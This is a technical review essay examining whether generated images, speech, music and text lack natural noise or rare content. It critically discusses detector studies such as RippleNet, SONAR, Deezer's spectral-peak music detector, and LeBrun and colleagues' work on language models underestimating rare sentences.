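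### Is the evidence in the texture or in the smooth areas?

Smooth areas should contain more evidence, because texture hides missing noise. Suppose a camera adds noise with a variance of 1 and a generator leaves it out. In a perfectly smooth patch, the variance falls from 1 to 0. In a patch where the scene itself has a variance of 100, it falls from 101 to 100. This 1% drop is too small to detect in a 16 × 16 patch, where an estimate of variance has a random error of about √(2/256), or 9%, even if all the pixels are independent. However, a generator's mistakes in the texture itself can only appear in textured areas.

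*Structured Local Differential Modeling for AI-Generated Image Detection* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this. Its detector, RippleNet, uses only two patches of 16 × 16 pixels, the most textured and the smoothest in the image, and processes them with separate networks. Around each pixel, it records how brightness changes over three successive steps in eight directions. After training on images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, it was 94.4% accurate on GenImage, a benchmark with eight generators, and averaged 92.2% on five newer generators, including two versions of FLUX.1.

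Accuracy on GenImage was 82.4% with only the smooth patch and 78.4% with only the textured patch. Yang and colleagues also replaced one patch at a time with a patch of medium texture.

| Generator | Textured + medium | Medium + smooth | Textured + smooth |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADM | 78.7% | 90.9% | 93.6% |
| VQDM | 78.8% | 90.8% | 92.2% |
| GLIDE | 85.9% | 93.2% | 96.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 96.3% | 96.9% | 98.8% |
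| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 96.0% | 96.9% | 98.6% |
| Wukong | 94.7% | 93.6% | 97.9% |
| Midjourney | 80.5% | 77.9% | 89.2% |
| BigGAN | 85.4% | 76.8% | 88.2% |
| Average | 87.0% | 89.6% | 94.4% |

The smooth patch matters more for detecting images from ADM, VQDM and GLIDE, and the textured patch for those from BigGAN. According to Yang and colleagues, smooth areas of generated images are often too smooth, without the weak fluctuations that sensor noise causes in photographs. Textured areas often lack the clear directional structure found in photographs.

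Hu, Hong and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in *S2F-Net*, which extends PatchCraft with a module that learns which frequencies to emphasise in the rich and the poor patches. Its accuracy averaged 90.49% on the same 17 generators. Removing the frequency weighting from the poor patches lowered that average by 5.37 points, compared with 0.21 for the rich patches. CycleGAN was an exception, with accuracy falling from 91.2% to 69.0% when the weighting was removed from the rich patches. Hu and colleagues conclude that complex texture masks the artifacts, although their introduction names high-entropy regions as the critical place to look.

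This test is less direct than the one with RippleNet because it left the patches in place. Removing both weightings lowered the score by 4.70 points, less than removing only the one for poor patches did, so some of the drop from removing that one alone must come from upsetting the balance between the two branches.

In both studies, smooth regions seem to carry more evidence than the noisiest ones. It is less certain that missing sensor noise is the reason. GenImage takes its photographs from ImageNet, and traces of JPEG compression are also easiest to see in smooth areas, so a detector could be recognising the photographs' compression history. When Yang and colleagues compressed the test images at quality 95, RippleNet's average precision (a ranking score on which 100% is perfect) fell from 99.7% to 67.5%. This drop would occur under either explanation, because compression removes faint noise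 and also gives real and generated images a shared history.

### Adding noise and measuring the response

A detector can add noise to an image and measure the effect, instead of looking for noise already there. *Efficient Zero-Shot AI-Generated Image Detection* (Sonoda and Srinivasan, 2026) does this with CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. The method shrinks the image to 224 × 224 pixels and adds weak random noise restricted to high frequencies. CLIP then turns both versions into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the picture. The score is the cosine similarity between the two embeddings. Embeddings of generated images tend to change less than those of photographs. The method needs no training on real or generated examples.

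| Benchmark | Generators | AUC | Best other training-free method |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFake | 34 | 0.881 | 0.779 |
| Semi-Truth | 5 | 0.841 | 0.779 |
| GenImage | 8 | 0.972 | 0.956 |

On OpenFake, the AUC ranged from 0.700 for Grok 2 to 0.973 for a modified version of SDXL. The method was also more than 600 times as fast as its closest competitor there. Sonoda and Srinivasan do not settle where to set the threshold, and the AUC measures only how well the method ranks images.

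They suggest that photographs react more strongly to added noise because their high frequencies hold more diverse detail. If generated images simply had too little noise, they would probably react more strongly than photographs. Adding noise with a variance of 1 raises the total by 25% in an image whose noise has a variance of 4, but doubles it in an image whose noise has a variance of 1. Shrinking a 1,024-pixel image to 224 pixels also discards roughly the top 78% of the frequencies along each axis, and with them most of the camera's pixel-level noise.

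Performance also depends heavily on the choice of network. Embeddings from the middle layers of CLIP worked best, and those from its early layers were barely better than guessing. The AUC on OpenFake was 0.680 with DINOv2, a vision model trained without captions, and 0.502 with a small version of its successor, DINOv3. The method evidently relies on something about how CLIP represents generated images, so its success is little evidence of how much noise they contain.

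### Measuring surprise pixel by pixel

The most direct approach is to estimate the entropy of each pixel and check whether the image is as unpredictable as it should be. *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (Cozzolino, Poggi and colleagues, 2024) does this with a lossless coder, a program that compresses images without discarding any information. The coder assigns a probability to every possible value of a pixel, and the number of bits needed to store the actual value is its surprisal.

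Cozzolino and colleagues' detector uses a coder, a neural network trained only on real images. The coder makes a half-size copy of the image by averaging each 2 × 2 block, then uses the copy to predict three of the four pixels in each block, since the average determines the fourth. It repeats this at three resolutions. The entropy H of the coder's probabilities for a pixel is the number of bits it expects to need to store that pixel. The detector subtracts H from the number of bits actually needed and averages this gap over the image. It subtracts H because an image of a crowd takes more bits to store than one of a blue sky, whether or not it is real. The gap is small for photographs and usually larger for generated images, especially at full resolution, so the detector also uses the increase in the gap from half to full resolution. A single such feature gave an AUC above 0.95 for several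 generators, including DALL-E, Midjourney and SDXL. Average accuracy was 3.4 percentage points above that of earlier detectors, without training on generated images.

Cozzolino and colleagues expect a mismatch to make the gap positive, but the sign depends on the kind of mismatch. Suppose the coder expects Gaussian noise with a variance of 1 and the image has noise with a variance of s². The average gap is then

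(s² − 1)/2 nats per pixel.

Noise that is twice as strong as expected gives a gap of +0.72 bits, and noise that is half as strong gives −0.36 bits. An image whose only fault is being too smooth should therefore take fewer bits to store than the coder predicts, unless the low noise is already predictable from the half-size copy. The positive gaps suggest that many generated images contain fine detail that is too strong or in the wrong place, and that missing noise is not their main fault.

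*RealHD* (2026) introduces a data set of more than 730,000 images and a lightweight detector that also uses entropy, specifically that of image noise, and reports competitive results.

A coder could also show whether smooth or noisy regions reveal more about a generator, because it gives the expected number of bits, H, for every pixel. Researchers could sort the pixels by H and see where generated and real images differ most. Cozzolino and colleagues map the expected and actual numbers of bits for one photograph and one generated image, but their detector averages over the whole picture, combining smooth regions such as sky with noisy ones such as trees.

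## How do synthetic speech and music differ from recordings in their noise?

Much of the noise in an audio recording comes and goes with the sounds that cause it, whereas a camera adds noise to every pixel. During a vowel, the vocal folds open and close a hundred or more times a second, and the resulting wave nearly repeats, so each cycle predicts the next quite well. During an "s" or an "f", the speaker forces air through a narrow gap, and the turbulence makes a hiss that never repeats. Turbulence also makes the sound of breaths and adds a little noise to most vowels. In music, the clearest example of a noise-like sound is a cymbal, which vibrates at a very large number of closely spaced frequencies. Room tone, the faint background noise of ventilation, distant traffic and the microphone's electronics, is present throughout.

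An "s" sound has most of its energy above about 4 kHz, while ventilation noise is mostly low-frequency. Even so, audio researchers have looked for errors mainly at high frequencies, where the regular harmonics of the voice are weak and hiss makes up much of the sound.

### What a vocoder has to fill in

A vocoder usually starts from a mel-spectrogram. *GAN Vocoder* (You, Kim and colleagues, 2021) used a typical format for speech with 22,050 samples a second, with 80 frequency bands updated every 256 samples. The vocoder therefore has to produce 22,050 samples from about 6,900 numbers each second. In a vowel, the regular pitch helps to determine the missing information, but in a hiss the spectrogram gives the loudness of each band at each moment and nothing determines the individual samples.

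You et al. say vocoding is hard partly because high frequencies are noise-like and because upsampling leaves audible patterns in the waveform. They didn't test the claim about noise, and it needs some qualification, because a vocoder can replace the original hiss with any other that has the right loudness, spectrum and timing. The difficulty is mostly in training, since a loss that compares waveforms sample by sample penalises such a hiss more than it penalises silence.

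### Frozen noise

In *Waveform Generation for Text-to-Speech Synthesis*, Juvela, Bollepalli and colleagues (2018) tried to make a network generate the noise itself. Earlier vocoders of the same type were trained to minimise squared error, so their output was close to an average and lacked hiss. Their developers added artificial noise afterwards. Juvela and colleagues instead used a GAN, which produced speech in overlapping frames of 512 samples (32 milliseconds), each centred on a moment when the vocal folds close.

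Each frame looked right by itself, but the generator repeated the same noise from frame to frame, which Juvela and colleagues called "frozen noise". If a burst of noise repeats exactly every 5 milliseconds, the sound has power only at multiples of 200 Hz, and a listener hears a buzz. The sound can have the right energy and roughly the right spectrum, yet its conditional entropy is zero, because one period determines the rest. The generator's inputs included random numbers, but these evidently had little effect on its output.

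The problem was worst in unvoiced sounds such as "s". For their listening tests, Juvela and colleagues replaced the network's output for those sounds with white noise passed through a filter that imitates the vocal tract. With this change, listeners found the GAN's male voice about as similar to the real speaker as that of WaveNet, a much slower autoregressive vocoder. The female voice did worse, partly because some frozen noise was audible in its voiced sounds too.

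### Better discriminators

The GAN vocoders that followed, such as MelGAN and HiFi-GAN, get much of their quality from discriminators that receive the waveform at several resolutions. You et al. trained six different generators with the same HiFi-GAN discriminators. The largest had 100 times as many parameters as the smallest, but listeners rated all six between 3.94 and 4.03 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.13 for recordings.

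Four of the six generators have no random input, so they always produce the same hiss from the same spectrogram, yet listeners rated them about as highly as the other two. A vocoder can apparently turn small irregularities in the spectrogram into something that sounds random, much as a computer's random number generator turns a seed into a long irregular sequence. But if the spectrogram were perfectly constant, a convolutional vocoder without random input would produce the same samples in every frame. Its output would be frozen noise that repeats every 256 samples and has power only at multiples of 86 Hz.

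The lower-resolution copies in these discriminators are also a weak point. MelGAN's developers made them by average pooling, which at its simplest replaces each pair of neighbouring samples with their mean. This leaves very little power near the top of the spectrum. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Fre-GAN*, argued that these discriminators therefore don't train the generator to produce high frequencies. They replaced the averaging with a wavelet transform, which splits the waveform into a low-frequency half and a high-frequency half without losing information. In a test of the smaller version of their vocoder, this change raised the listeners' rating from 4.12 to 4.25, while recordings scored 4.39. The larger version scored within 0.03 points of recordings. Averaging can't be the whole problem, though, because one of the discriminators receives the waveform at full resolution.

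In *Avocodo*, Bak, Lee and colleagues (2022) found two kinds of error in the high frequencies of GAN vocoders. Spectrograms of the output showed steady horizontal lines and mirror images of the low frequencies, the same copies that zero insertion produces in images. Bak and colleagues kept the generator's upsampling layers and added a discriminator that receives the sound split into 16 bands, each 689 Hz wide, or 64 narrower ones. Because each band enters as a separate signal, strong low frequencies can't mask faint high-frequency hiss. This is a sensible answer to a problem Schwarz and colleagues had found in image discriminators, which give poor feedback at weak frequencies. The new vocoder sounded better than HiFi-GAN and had fewer visible artifacts.

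### Missing phase and aliasing

Shen, Ren and Sun (2024), in *FA-GAN*, distinguished these upsampling errors from blurring, which they attributed to missing phase information. They added a parallel branch to correct the upsampling by estimating how much neighbouring outputs overlap and dividing by that estimate. They also added a loss on the real and imaginary parts of the spectrum, which together contain the phase, to reduce the blurring. Their measure of spectral error rose from 0.808 to 0.835 without the new upsampling, and to 0.862 without the new loss.

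A loss on phase can help with vowels, where the phase is largely predictable. In a hiss the phase is random, so the same loss pulls the output towards silence, and the discriminators have to counteract it. The improvement that Shen and colleagues measured is therefore probably not in the noise.

The upsampling errors have persisted. According to *Aliasing-Free Neural Audio Synthesis* (2025), the transposed convolutions in recent vocoders still leave mirrored copies of the low frequencies, and activations add harmonics above the frequency limit, which fold back into the audible range. Neural codecs have similar decoders. The proposed design replaces transposed convolution with ordinary resampling and uses smoother versions of the activations. One of its techniques, antiderivative anti-aliasing, replaces the value of an activation f at each sample with its average between two successive inputs,

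[F(xₙ) − F(xₙ₋₁)] / (xₙ − xₙ₋₁),

where F is the antiderivative of f. The averaging weakens the new high frequencies before they can fold back.

### Comparing two bands of speech

Vocoder developers mostly measure how natural the output sounds, but detectors can use relations in the signal that listeners don't notice. SONAR, a speech detector presented by Hidekel and colleagues in 2026, uses the relation between the bottom (0 to 4 kHz) and the top (7 to 8 kHz) of the spectrum. The correlation between these bands is about 0.6 in real speech and around zero or below in fake speech. The balance of energy between high and low frequencies also differed consistently between real and fake speech.

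A generator that fills the top band with a steady hiss, whatever the speaker is saying, would produce such a drop in correlation. However, a change in the pauses could do the same. Suppose a clip consists of 60% vowels, 20% "s" sounds and 20% pauses, with these loudness levels:

| Sound | 0–4 kHz | 7–8 kHz |
|---|---|---|
| Vowel | 60 dB | 25 dB |
| "s" | 40 dB | 45 dB |
| Pause | 20 dB | 10 dB |

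Over the whole clip, the correlation between the two levels is +0.29. Without the pauses, it is −1, because the vowels are louder in the low band and the "s" sounds are louder in the high band. So if Hidekel and colleagues correlated loudness over time, as their term "co-modulation" suggests, part of the difference could come from the length of the pauses rather than the quality of the hiss.

### How SONAR works

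SONAR has two branches, each with its own copy of XLSR, a large speech network pretrained on more than 400,000 hours of recordings in 128 languages. One copy receives the unfiltered waveform. The other receives a version made by 30 short filters that suppress slow variations and a small trained layer that mixes their outputs into one signal.

Each filter has five weights. The middle one should be −1, and the other four should add up to 1. In effect, the filter predicts each sample from its four nearest neighbours and outputs the error, which is small for a smooth wave and large for hiss. For example, a filter with weights of (0, ½, −1, ½, 0) multiplies amplitude at angular frequency ω by 2 sin²(ω/2). At SONAR's rate of 16,000 samples a second, a 7.5 kHz wave comes out of this filter about 100 times as strong as a 500 Hz wave of the same original amplitude.

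The constraints don't guarantee a high-pass filter, though. The weights (½, 0, −1, 0, ½) also satisfy them and give a gain of 2 sin² ω, which is greatest at 4 kHz and zero at 8 kHz. Training determines the weights, so the noise branch may rely on the middle of the spectrum as much as on the 7 to 8 kHz band.

The alignment loss compares the two branches. At each moment, each branch outputs 1,024 numbers, and a softmax converts them into probabilities, p for one branch and q for the other. The loss uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

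JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m), with m = (p + q)/2,

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Measured in bits, JS is 0 when p and q are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all. For real speech, the loss is the average JS over the clip. For fake speech, it is 1 minus that average. Training therefore pushes the two branches to agree about real speech and disagree about fake speech. Hidekel and colleagues add this loss, with a weight of 1, to an ordinary classification loss. An attention layer then merges the branches, and an existing classifier called AASIST gives the verdict.

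After training, the similarity between the two branches' outputs was close to 1 for real speech and about −0.2 for fakes. This is weak evidence about speech itself, because the loss uses the labels to reward this pattern. Each branch could separately learn to recognise real speech and produce the same output for it, even if the low and high frequencies were unrelated.

### How much the noise branch adds

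Hidekel and colleagues trained SONAR on data from the 2019 edition of ASVspoof, a series of challenges in detecting synthetic speech. They tested it on two parts of the 2021 edition and on In-the-Wild, a collection of recordings and deepfakes from outside the laboratory. The table gives equal error rates, so lower is better.

| Detector | ASVspoof 2021, logical access | ASVspoof 2021, deepfake | In-the-Wild |
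|---|---|---|---|
| XLSR with AASIST (published result) | 1.90% | 3.69% | 10.46% |
| Two XLSR branches, without filters or alignment loss | 2.93% | 2.54% | 8.91% |
| SONAR, mean of three runs | 1.68% | 1.95% | 6.8% |
| SONAR, best run | 1.55% | 1.57% | 6.00% |
| XLSR-Mamba (published result) | 0.93% | 1.88% | 6.71% |
| XLSR-Mamba with SONAR's noise branch, best run | 1.20% | 1.45% | 5.43% |

The model in the second row is the fairest comparison with SONAR on In-the-Wild because the two are the same size. SONAR has 642 million parameters, about twice as many as a single-branch detector, and some of its advantage over the published baseline comes from the second encoder. Compared with the model of equal size, the filters and the alignment loss together lower the error rate by 2.1 percentage points on average, or 2.9 in the best run.

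Neither the filters nor the alignment loss reduces the error much on its own. The error on In-the-Wild was 8.50% with only the filters and 8.44% with only the loss. With both, but with the filters fixed instead of trained, it was 8.20%. Hidekel and colleagues conclude that a detector has to learn which residuals to use and how they relate to the content, which seems reasonable.

But XLSR-Mamba, which has no noise branch, had an error of 6.71%, slightly lower than SONAR's average. Its developers averaged several saved versions of the network, which usually lowers the error, while Hidekel and colleagues did not. Adding the noise branch to XLSR-Mamba lowered its error to 5.8% on average. The noise branch therefore seems to improve a strong detector, but a different network design can help as much.

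### How much evidence is in the high band?

Hidekel and colleagues attribute the poor performance of earlier detectors on new data to spectral bias, partly in the detectors themselves. A network trained to classify speech can rely on the strong low frequencies in its training data and miss faint errors at high frequencies. SONAR could therefore outperform other detectors just by learning more from the high frequencies, even if generators made no more errors there than elsewhere.

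To test this, they removed everything below 4 kHz from the In-the-Wild clips, passed the remaining sound through encoders trained on full speech, and fitted a linear classifier to the outputs.

| Encoder | Usual training | Training with SONAR |
|---|---|---|
| XLSR with AASIST | 32.51% | 26.57% |
| XLSR-Mamba | 29.77% | 26.08% |

Hidekel and colleagues describe the ordinary detectors as effectively blind to high-frequency artifacts, but their error rates are below the 50% expected from random guessing. SONAR's training lowers the error rate to about 26%, which is still more than four times that of the best full-band run, so the high band alone is weak evidence. A detector trained from the start on high frequencies might do better, because these encoders had learned from speech that included low frequencies.

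In another test, they reduced the sampling rate of the clips, and SONAR's error rose steadily from about 6% at 16,000 samples a second to nearly 50% at 4,000. They take this as direct evidence that SONAR uses high-frequency artifacts. But a clip with 4,000 samples a second contains nothing above 2 kHz, so it has lost most of its consonants as well as any high-frequency artifacts, and it sounds unlike anything in the training data. SONAR would probably fail on such clips whatever it relied on.

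In the most informative test, Hidekel and colleagues passed every clip, real or fake, through a neural codec, the Descript Audio Codec (DAC), whose decoder regenerated the hiss. A detector that recognised real speech mainly by its natural noise should have done much worse on these clips. SONAR's equal error rate rose only from 6.00% to 8.60%, and its AUC fell from 0.977 to 0.953. Its scores also ranked the clips in nearly the same order as before, with a rank correlation of 0.944. Either DAC preserves the relation between the bands rather well, or SONAR relies largely on something else.

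These figures don't show whether the codec made real speech look more fake. The equal error rate uses a new threshold for each test, and AUC and rank correlation depend only on the order of the scores, so a uniform shift towards "fake" would leave all of them unchanged. In a service with a fixed threshold, such a shift would cause more false alarms. For conventional compression, Hidekel and colleagues measured the shift directly and found it was 0.08 on a probability scale from 0 to 1 for both MP3 and Opus at low bit rates.

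### Regular peaks in generated music

The best-understood artifact in generated music is a set of narrow peaks in the spectrum, not a failure to model noise. In *A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* (2025), Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and colleagues at the streaming company Deezer traced these peaks to deconvolution, also called transposed convolution.

The values inside a decoder usually have an average well above or below zero, which produces a strong peak at zero frequency. A deconvolution layer with stride k lengthens its input k times by inserting zeros between the values. As in images, this copies the peak to every multiple of the input's sampling rate, f_s. The output can hold frequencies up to k f_s/2, so it has ⌊k/2⌋ + 1 peaks including the original, or 5 for a stride of 8.

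When one such layer follows another, each copies the peaks made by those before it. EnCodec, a neural codec that several music generators use, has strides of 8, 5, 4 and 2, which multiply to 320, so the formula predicts 161 peaks. In the 48 kHz version, the decoder receives 150 sets of values a second, which puts a peak every 150 Hz from 0 Hz to 24 kHz. A vocoder with a constant input would have the same kind of spectrum, because it also repeats the same operation at every step.

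A filter of the same length as the stride, with equal weights, would cancel every peak except the one at zero, but Afchar and colleagues argue that training is unlikely to find weights that remove all the copies. To test whether the training data matter, they trained DAC four times, twice on the same music with different random seeds and once on each of two other collections. The peaks were in the same places every time, so the architecture determines where they can be, but their heights varied slightly with training.

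Their detector averages the spectrum over a whole track, subtracts the smooth background and passes the remaining peaks to a logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers. It correctly classified more than 99.6% of tracks from each of three open models and 99.87% of real tracks. In a separate test on commercial generators, the detector, which had about 10,000 parameters, identified every song from the versions of Suno and Udio in its training set. It also identified at least 99.9% of songs from two older versions of Suno, but only 39.83% from an older version of Udio, possibly because that version had a different architecture. SpecTTTra, a transformer with 20 million parameters, identified 96% of those Udio songs, so they must contain evidence that the smaller detector missed.

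Averaging works because the peaks stay at the same frequencies. Thirty seconds of music at 44,100 samples a second contains about 80 separate stretches of 16,384 samples. Within one stretch, the level of a hiss at any single frequency varies randomly by several decibels. Averaging 80 stretches reduces this variation to about half a decibel, so a steady peak of 2 dB stands out. Averaging also blurs the notes of the melody together.

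These peaks are the same in every song from a given decoder, so they are among the most predictable parts of the recording. They don't depend on how well the generator reproduces noisy sounds, since it could leave peaks even with perfect cymbals and breaths, or produce poor cymbals without any peaks. The detector's success is therefore not evidence that music generators reproduce noise inaccurately.

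### Speed changes and new generators

Recent systems still produce these peaks. In *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection*, Dugelay, Barand and colleagues (2026) retrained the peak detector on 5,000 songs from Suno v5 and 5,000 real tracks. It reached an F1 score of 0.998 out of 1. F1 combines the share of fakes caught with the share of flagged tracks that are fake.

Changing the playback speed by up to about 40% reduced the F1 score to 0.008. A 10% increase in speed moves a peak from 8 kHz to 8.8 kHz, where the classifier doesn't expect one. Dugelay and colleagues solved this by putting frequency on a logarithmic scale. Speeding a song up by a factor α multiplies every frequency f by α, and since

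log(αf) = log f + log α,

the whole pattern moves sideways by the same distance without changing shape. Their detector slides one learned pattern along the spectrum and uses the best match. With speed-changed songs in its training data, it reached an F1 score of 0.986 on them. The position of the match also gave the speed factor, with an average error of 0.0004.

Shifting the pitch without changing the length of the song is harder to handle, because it also weakens the peaks. The new detector still ranked pitch-shifted Suno v5 songs well, with an AUC of 0.963, but its F1 score was only 0.279 because most of the fakes scored below the usual threshold. A user would have to set a new threshold.

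Dugelay and colleagues also say that a peak detector needs retraining for each new generator. The largest test of this is in *MUSEBENCH* (Liu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026), which assembled more than 361,000 tracks, including songs from ten generators. Deezer's peak detector had a balanced accuracy of 97.6% when trained on songs from all ten. Liu, Meerza and colleagues then left one generator at a time out of the training data and measured the share of its songs that the detector missed.

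| Generator | Missed, generator in training data | Missed, generator left out |
|---|---|---|
| Mustango | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| MAGNeT | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Suno | 1.4% | 1.7% |
| MusicGen | 0.3% | 3.4% |
| JASCO | 0.9% | 7.9% |
| AudioLDM2 | 0.3% | 15.9% |
| Udio | 3.6% | 61.3% |
| Stable Audio Open | 1.8% | 92.7% |
| Riffusion | 3.6% | 96.6% |
| Lyria RealTime | 15.6% | 97.3% |

The detector missed fewer than 8% of the songs from five of the left-out generators and more than 90% of those from three others, with AudioLDM2 and Udio in between. Liu and colleagues suggest that generators with overlapping training data may resemble one another. A shared decoder, such as EnCodec's in MusicGen and MAGNeT, better explains this detector's results, because Afchar and colleagues found the same peaks whatever music they trained on.

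Liu and colleagues also tested the detector on altered versions of the generated songs. It missed 2.8% of the unaltered songs, 7.7% after AAC compression, 12.3% after MP3 compression and 19.6% after they added random noise, which makes the peaks harder to see. When they changed both pitch and speed, it missed 93.6%.

Other detectors in the comparison use whole spectrograms and don't depend on the peaks. The best of them, a convolutional network called ResNet18, missed less than 1% of the songs from any generator left out of its training. But it wrongly labelled as generated 71.6% of 8,672 human recordings from an unfamiliar collection, all uploaded before 2010. It had probably learned differences between the collections as well as signs of generation. The peak detector mislabelled only 5.6% of these recordings. Liu and colleagues warn that this low rate may partly reflect the detector's tendency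 to label music as human, since it missed nearly all the songs from several unfamiliar generators.

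## Do language models underestimate rare text?

The closest equivalent in text to hiss or film grain is a word or sentence that readers could not have predicted. An engineer can record hiss repeatedly to learn its statistics, but most sentences longer than a few words occur only once, so it is hard to tell whether a language model gives them too little probability.

### The heavy tail of language

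A few words and phrases make up much of any text. The rest is a heavy tail of expressions that are each very rare but together carry a large share of the probability. The Good–Turing estimate measures how much of the tail a sample has missed. If N₁ of the N items in a sample occurred exactly once, the chance that the next item will be new is about N₁/N. For example, if 3 million of 10 million three-word sequences occurred once, the next sequence has about a 30% chance of being new.

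In *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) applied this estimate to part of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. For sequences of three or more words, the chance of seeing a new one was still substantial after 10 million samples.

Counting how often a sentence has appeared can't give the probability of a new one. LeBrun and colleagues compare a sentence about a Montreal park pond full of Diet Coke with a string of half-English gibberish. Probably nobody had written either before, so both have a count of zero, but the first is far more probable. Perplexity, the usual score for language models, can't show whether a model gives a particular sentence the right probability. It is the exponential of the average surprisal per token (in nats), so it measures how well the model predicts new text overall.

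### A language with known probabilities

LeBrun and colleagues avoided this problem by using one language model as the ground truth for others. They trained a model with the design of GPT-2-medium, a mid-sized version of OpenAI's 2019 model, from scratch on 1.5 million sentences from OpenWebText. They defined an artificial language as whatever this model generates. The language isn't quite English (in one sample sentence, a woman's husband is called Elizabeth), but a computer can calculate the exact probability p of every sentence in it.

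Next they sampled a million sentences from this language and trained new models on them. These were GPT-2 networks and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time. On 500,000 further sentences from the artificial language, they compared each new model's probability q with the true p:

error(x) = log q(x) − log p(x).

A negative error means the model underestimates the sentence's probability. Most errors were negative, and they grew disproportionately as sentences became rarer. GPT-2-medium did slightly better than GPT-2-small, but the difference was mostly within the margin of error.

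By the fifth pass, the error on the training sentences had shrunk to about zero for both rare and common sentences. On new sentences the error stayed negative, and the gap between rare and common ones hardly changed. The network could therefore represent the probabilities of rare sentences, so it wasn't underfitting, but it didn't generalise to rare sentences outside its training set.

LeBrun and colleagues trained larger models on 30 million sentences, with fresh ones in every round. More data reduced the error at first, but the error then levelled off below zero. The models' perplexities on new text from the artificial language show how much data and size each contributed. Because the language's entropy is constant, any fall in log perplexity is a fall in the model's error.

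| Change | Perplexity | Fall in error per token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small to medium, 1 million sentences | 26.66 to 25.42 | 0.05 nats |
| GPT-2-medium, 1 million to 30 million sentences | 25.42 to 21.60 | 0.16 nats |
| GPT-2-medium to large, 30 million sentences | 21.60 to 21.32 | 0.01 nats |

A gain of 0.16 nats per token raises the probability of a 20-token sentence by a factor of about 26.

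### What any imperfect model would show

Underestimation on average is no discovery. The mean error over sentences drawn from the true language is

E[log q(x) − log p(x)] = −KL(p‖q),

and the Kullback–Leibler divergence is never negative, so every imperfect model underestimates true samples on average. Suppose a model gives a fair coin a 60% chance of landing heads. Its error is +0.26 bits on heads and −0.32 bits on tails, which averages to −0.03. As *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) notes, single log-ratios can have either sign even though their mean can't.

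Some of the growth in error with rarity is also expected. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) shows that the divergence for a whole text is the sum of the expected divergences at each token. Longer sentences collect more of these small errors and are also rarer. LeBrun and colleagues checked this by multiplying the average error per token by sentence length. The actual error exceeded this prediction as sentences got longer, so length doesn't explain all of the growth.

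Probabilities must add up to 1, so a model that underestimates some strings has to overestimate others. LeBrun and colleagues found that the model did not overestimate common sentences. They then damaged the test sentences by swapping, deleting, inserting and replacing tokens, up to 30 times each. After a few changes the model's probabilities were about right, and after more they were too high. Strings of randomly chosen tokens also got too much probability. The model therefore did assign probability to rare strings, but too much of it went to gibberish.

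### Predictable languages were harder

The result hardest to reconcile with the idea that generators fail on the unpredictable part of a signal came from changing the entropy of the artificial language. LeBrun and colleagues did this by adjusting the temperature T, which divides a model's scores before they become probabilities. Lowering T makes the most likely tokens even more likely. For example, probabilities of 80% and 20% at T = 1 become about 88% and 12% at T = 0.7. The main experiments used T = 0.85, and for this test the researchers trained GPT-2-medium on languages with temperatures of 0.70, 0.85, 1.00 and 1.15.

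Errors were smallest for the high-temperature languages, which are less predictable, at nearly every level of sentence probability. If unpredictability caused the errors, these languages should have had the largest ones. LeBrun and colleagues conclude that language models tend to spread probability too evenly, which leads to smaller errors when probability in the true language is also spread out.

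Comparing sentences of equal probability exaggerates the effect, though. The trained models had a perplexity of about 12 on the T = 0.70 language and 291 on the T = 1.15 language, or roughly 2.5 and 5.7 nats per token. A sentence with a log probability of −60 therefore has about 24 tokens in the first language and 11 in the second, so the model has about twice as many chances to err in the first. This could explain much of the difference, but even then the result would not be evidence that high entropy is the problem.

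The experiment was also small by current standards. It used thirty million sentences of at most 128 tokens, or fewer than 4 billion tokens in total, while developers now train on trillions. The true language came from the same family of networks as most of the models learning it, which should have made it easier for them to learn. LeBrun and colleagues think natural language probably has more structure than their artificial one, and their temperature result suggests that more structure makes the errors worse.

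### Rare words in larger models

Most studies of natural text can't calculate errors this way. *FreqBLiMP* (2026), for example, tested base models, which are trained only to predict text and not to act as assistants. In every one, the likelihood of a grammatical sentence fell steadily as its words became rarer. Even a perfect model would show this pattern, because rare words are less likely.

Comparing models on the same text can still reveal an error. Chung and Kim (2025), in *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training*, varied the number of distinct tokens a model can use and measured the loss (average surprisal) on whole words. The figures below show the loss in nats for the 20,000 rarest words.

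| Model and training data | 24,000 tokens in vocabulary | 196,000 tokens in vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| 85 million parameters, 10 billion tokens | 11.18 | 13.40 |
| 85 million parameters, 30 billion tokens | 10.20 | 11.79 |
| 450 million parameters, 10 billion tokens | 9.69 | 12.76 |

The true probabilities of these words don't depend on the vocabulary, so the rise from 11.18 to 13.40 must be model error. The model gives these words about a ninth of the probability it could. The overall loss still fell, because the larger vocabulary helped with the 2,500 most frequent words, which account for about three quarters of the total. A developer who chooses a vocabulary by overall loss will therefore accept worse estimates of rare words.

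Chung and Kim argue that larger models also benefit mainly through frequent words. That is true of the total loss, but in the table a larger model lowers the loss on a rare word by as much as 1.5 nats, and more data also helps.

Rare tokens, like the low-variance modes of an image, are also slow to learn. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) found that models learn them substantially later than frequent ones. However, longer training won't remove every error. *The Fair Language Model Paradox* (2024) shows that strengthening weight decay, a common technique that pulls a network's weights towards zero, raises the loss on rare tokens faster than on frequent ones. This holds even when training has reached the best possible solution.

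*When Graph Language Models Go Beyond Memorization* (2026) examined models that generate graphs written as sequences, rather than prose. On one data set, the rank correlation between true and generated frequencies was 0.91 for common patterns and 0.42 for rare ones. Some rare patterns never appeared in the output.

### Too much entropy, then too little

Another test compares the average entropy of a model's predictions while it generates text with its average loss on human text. The two are equal in a perfect model. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) found that the entropy was higher than the loss in base models with up to 72 billion parameters, and that the gap widened as the generated text grew longer.

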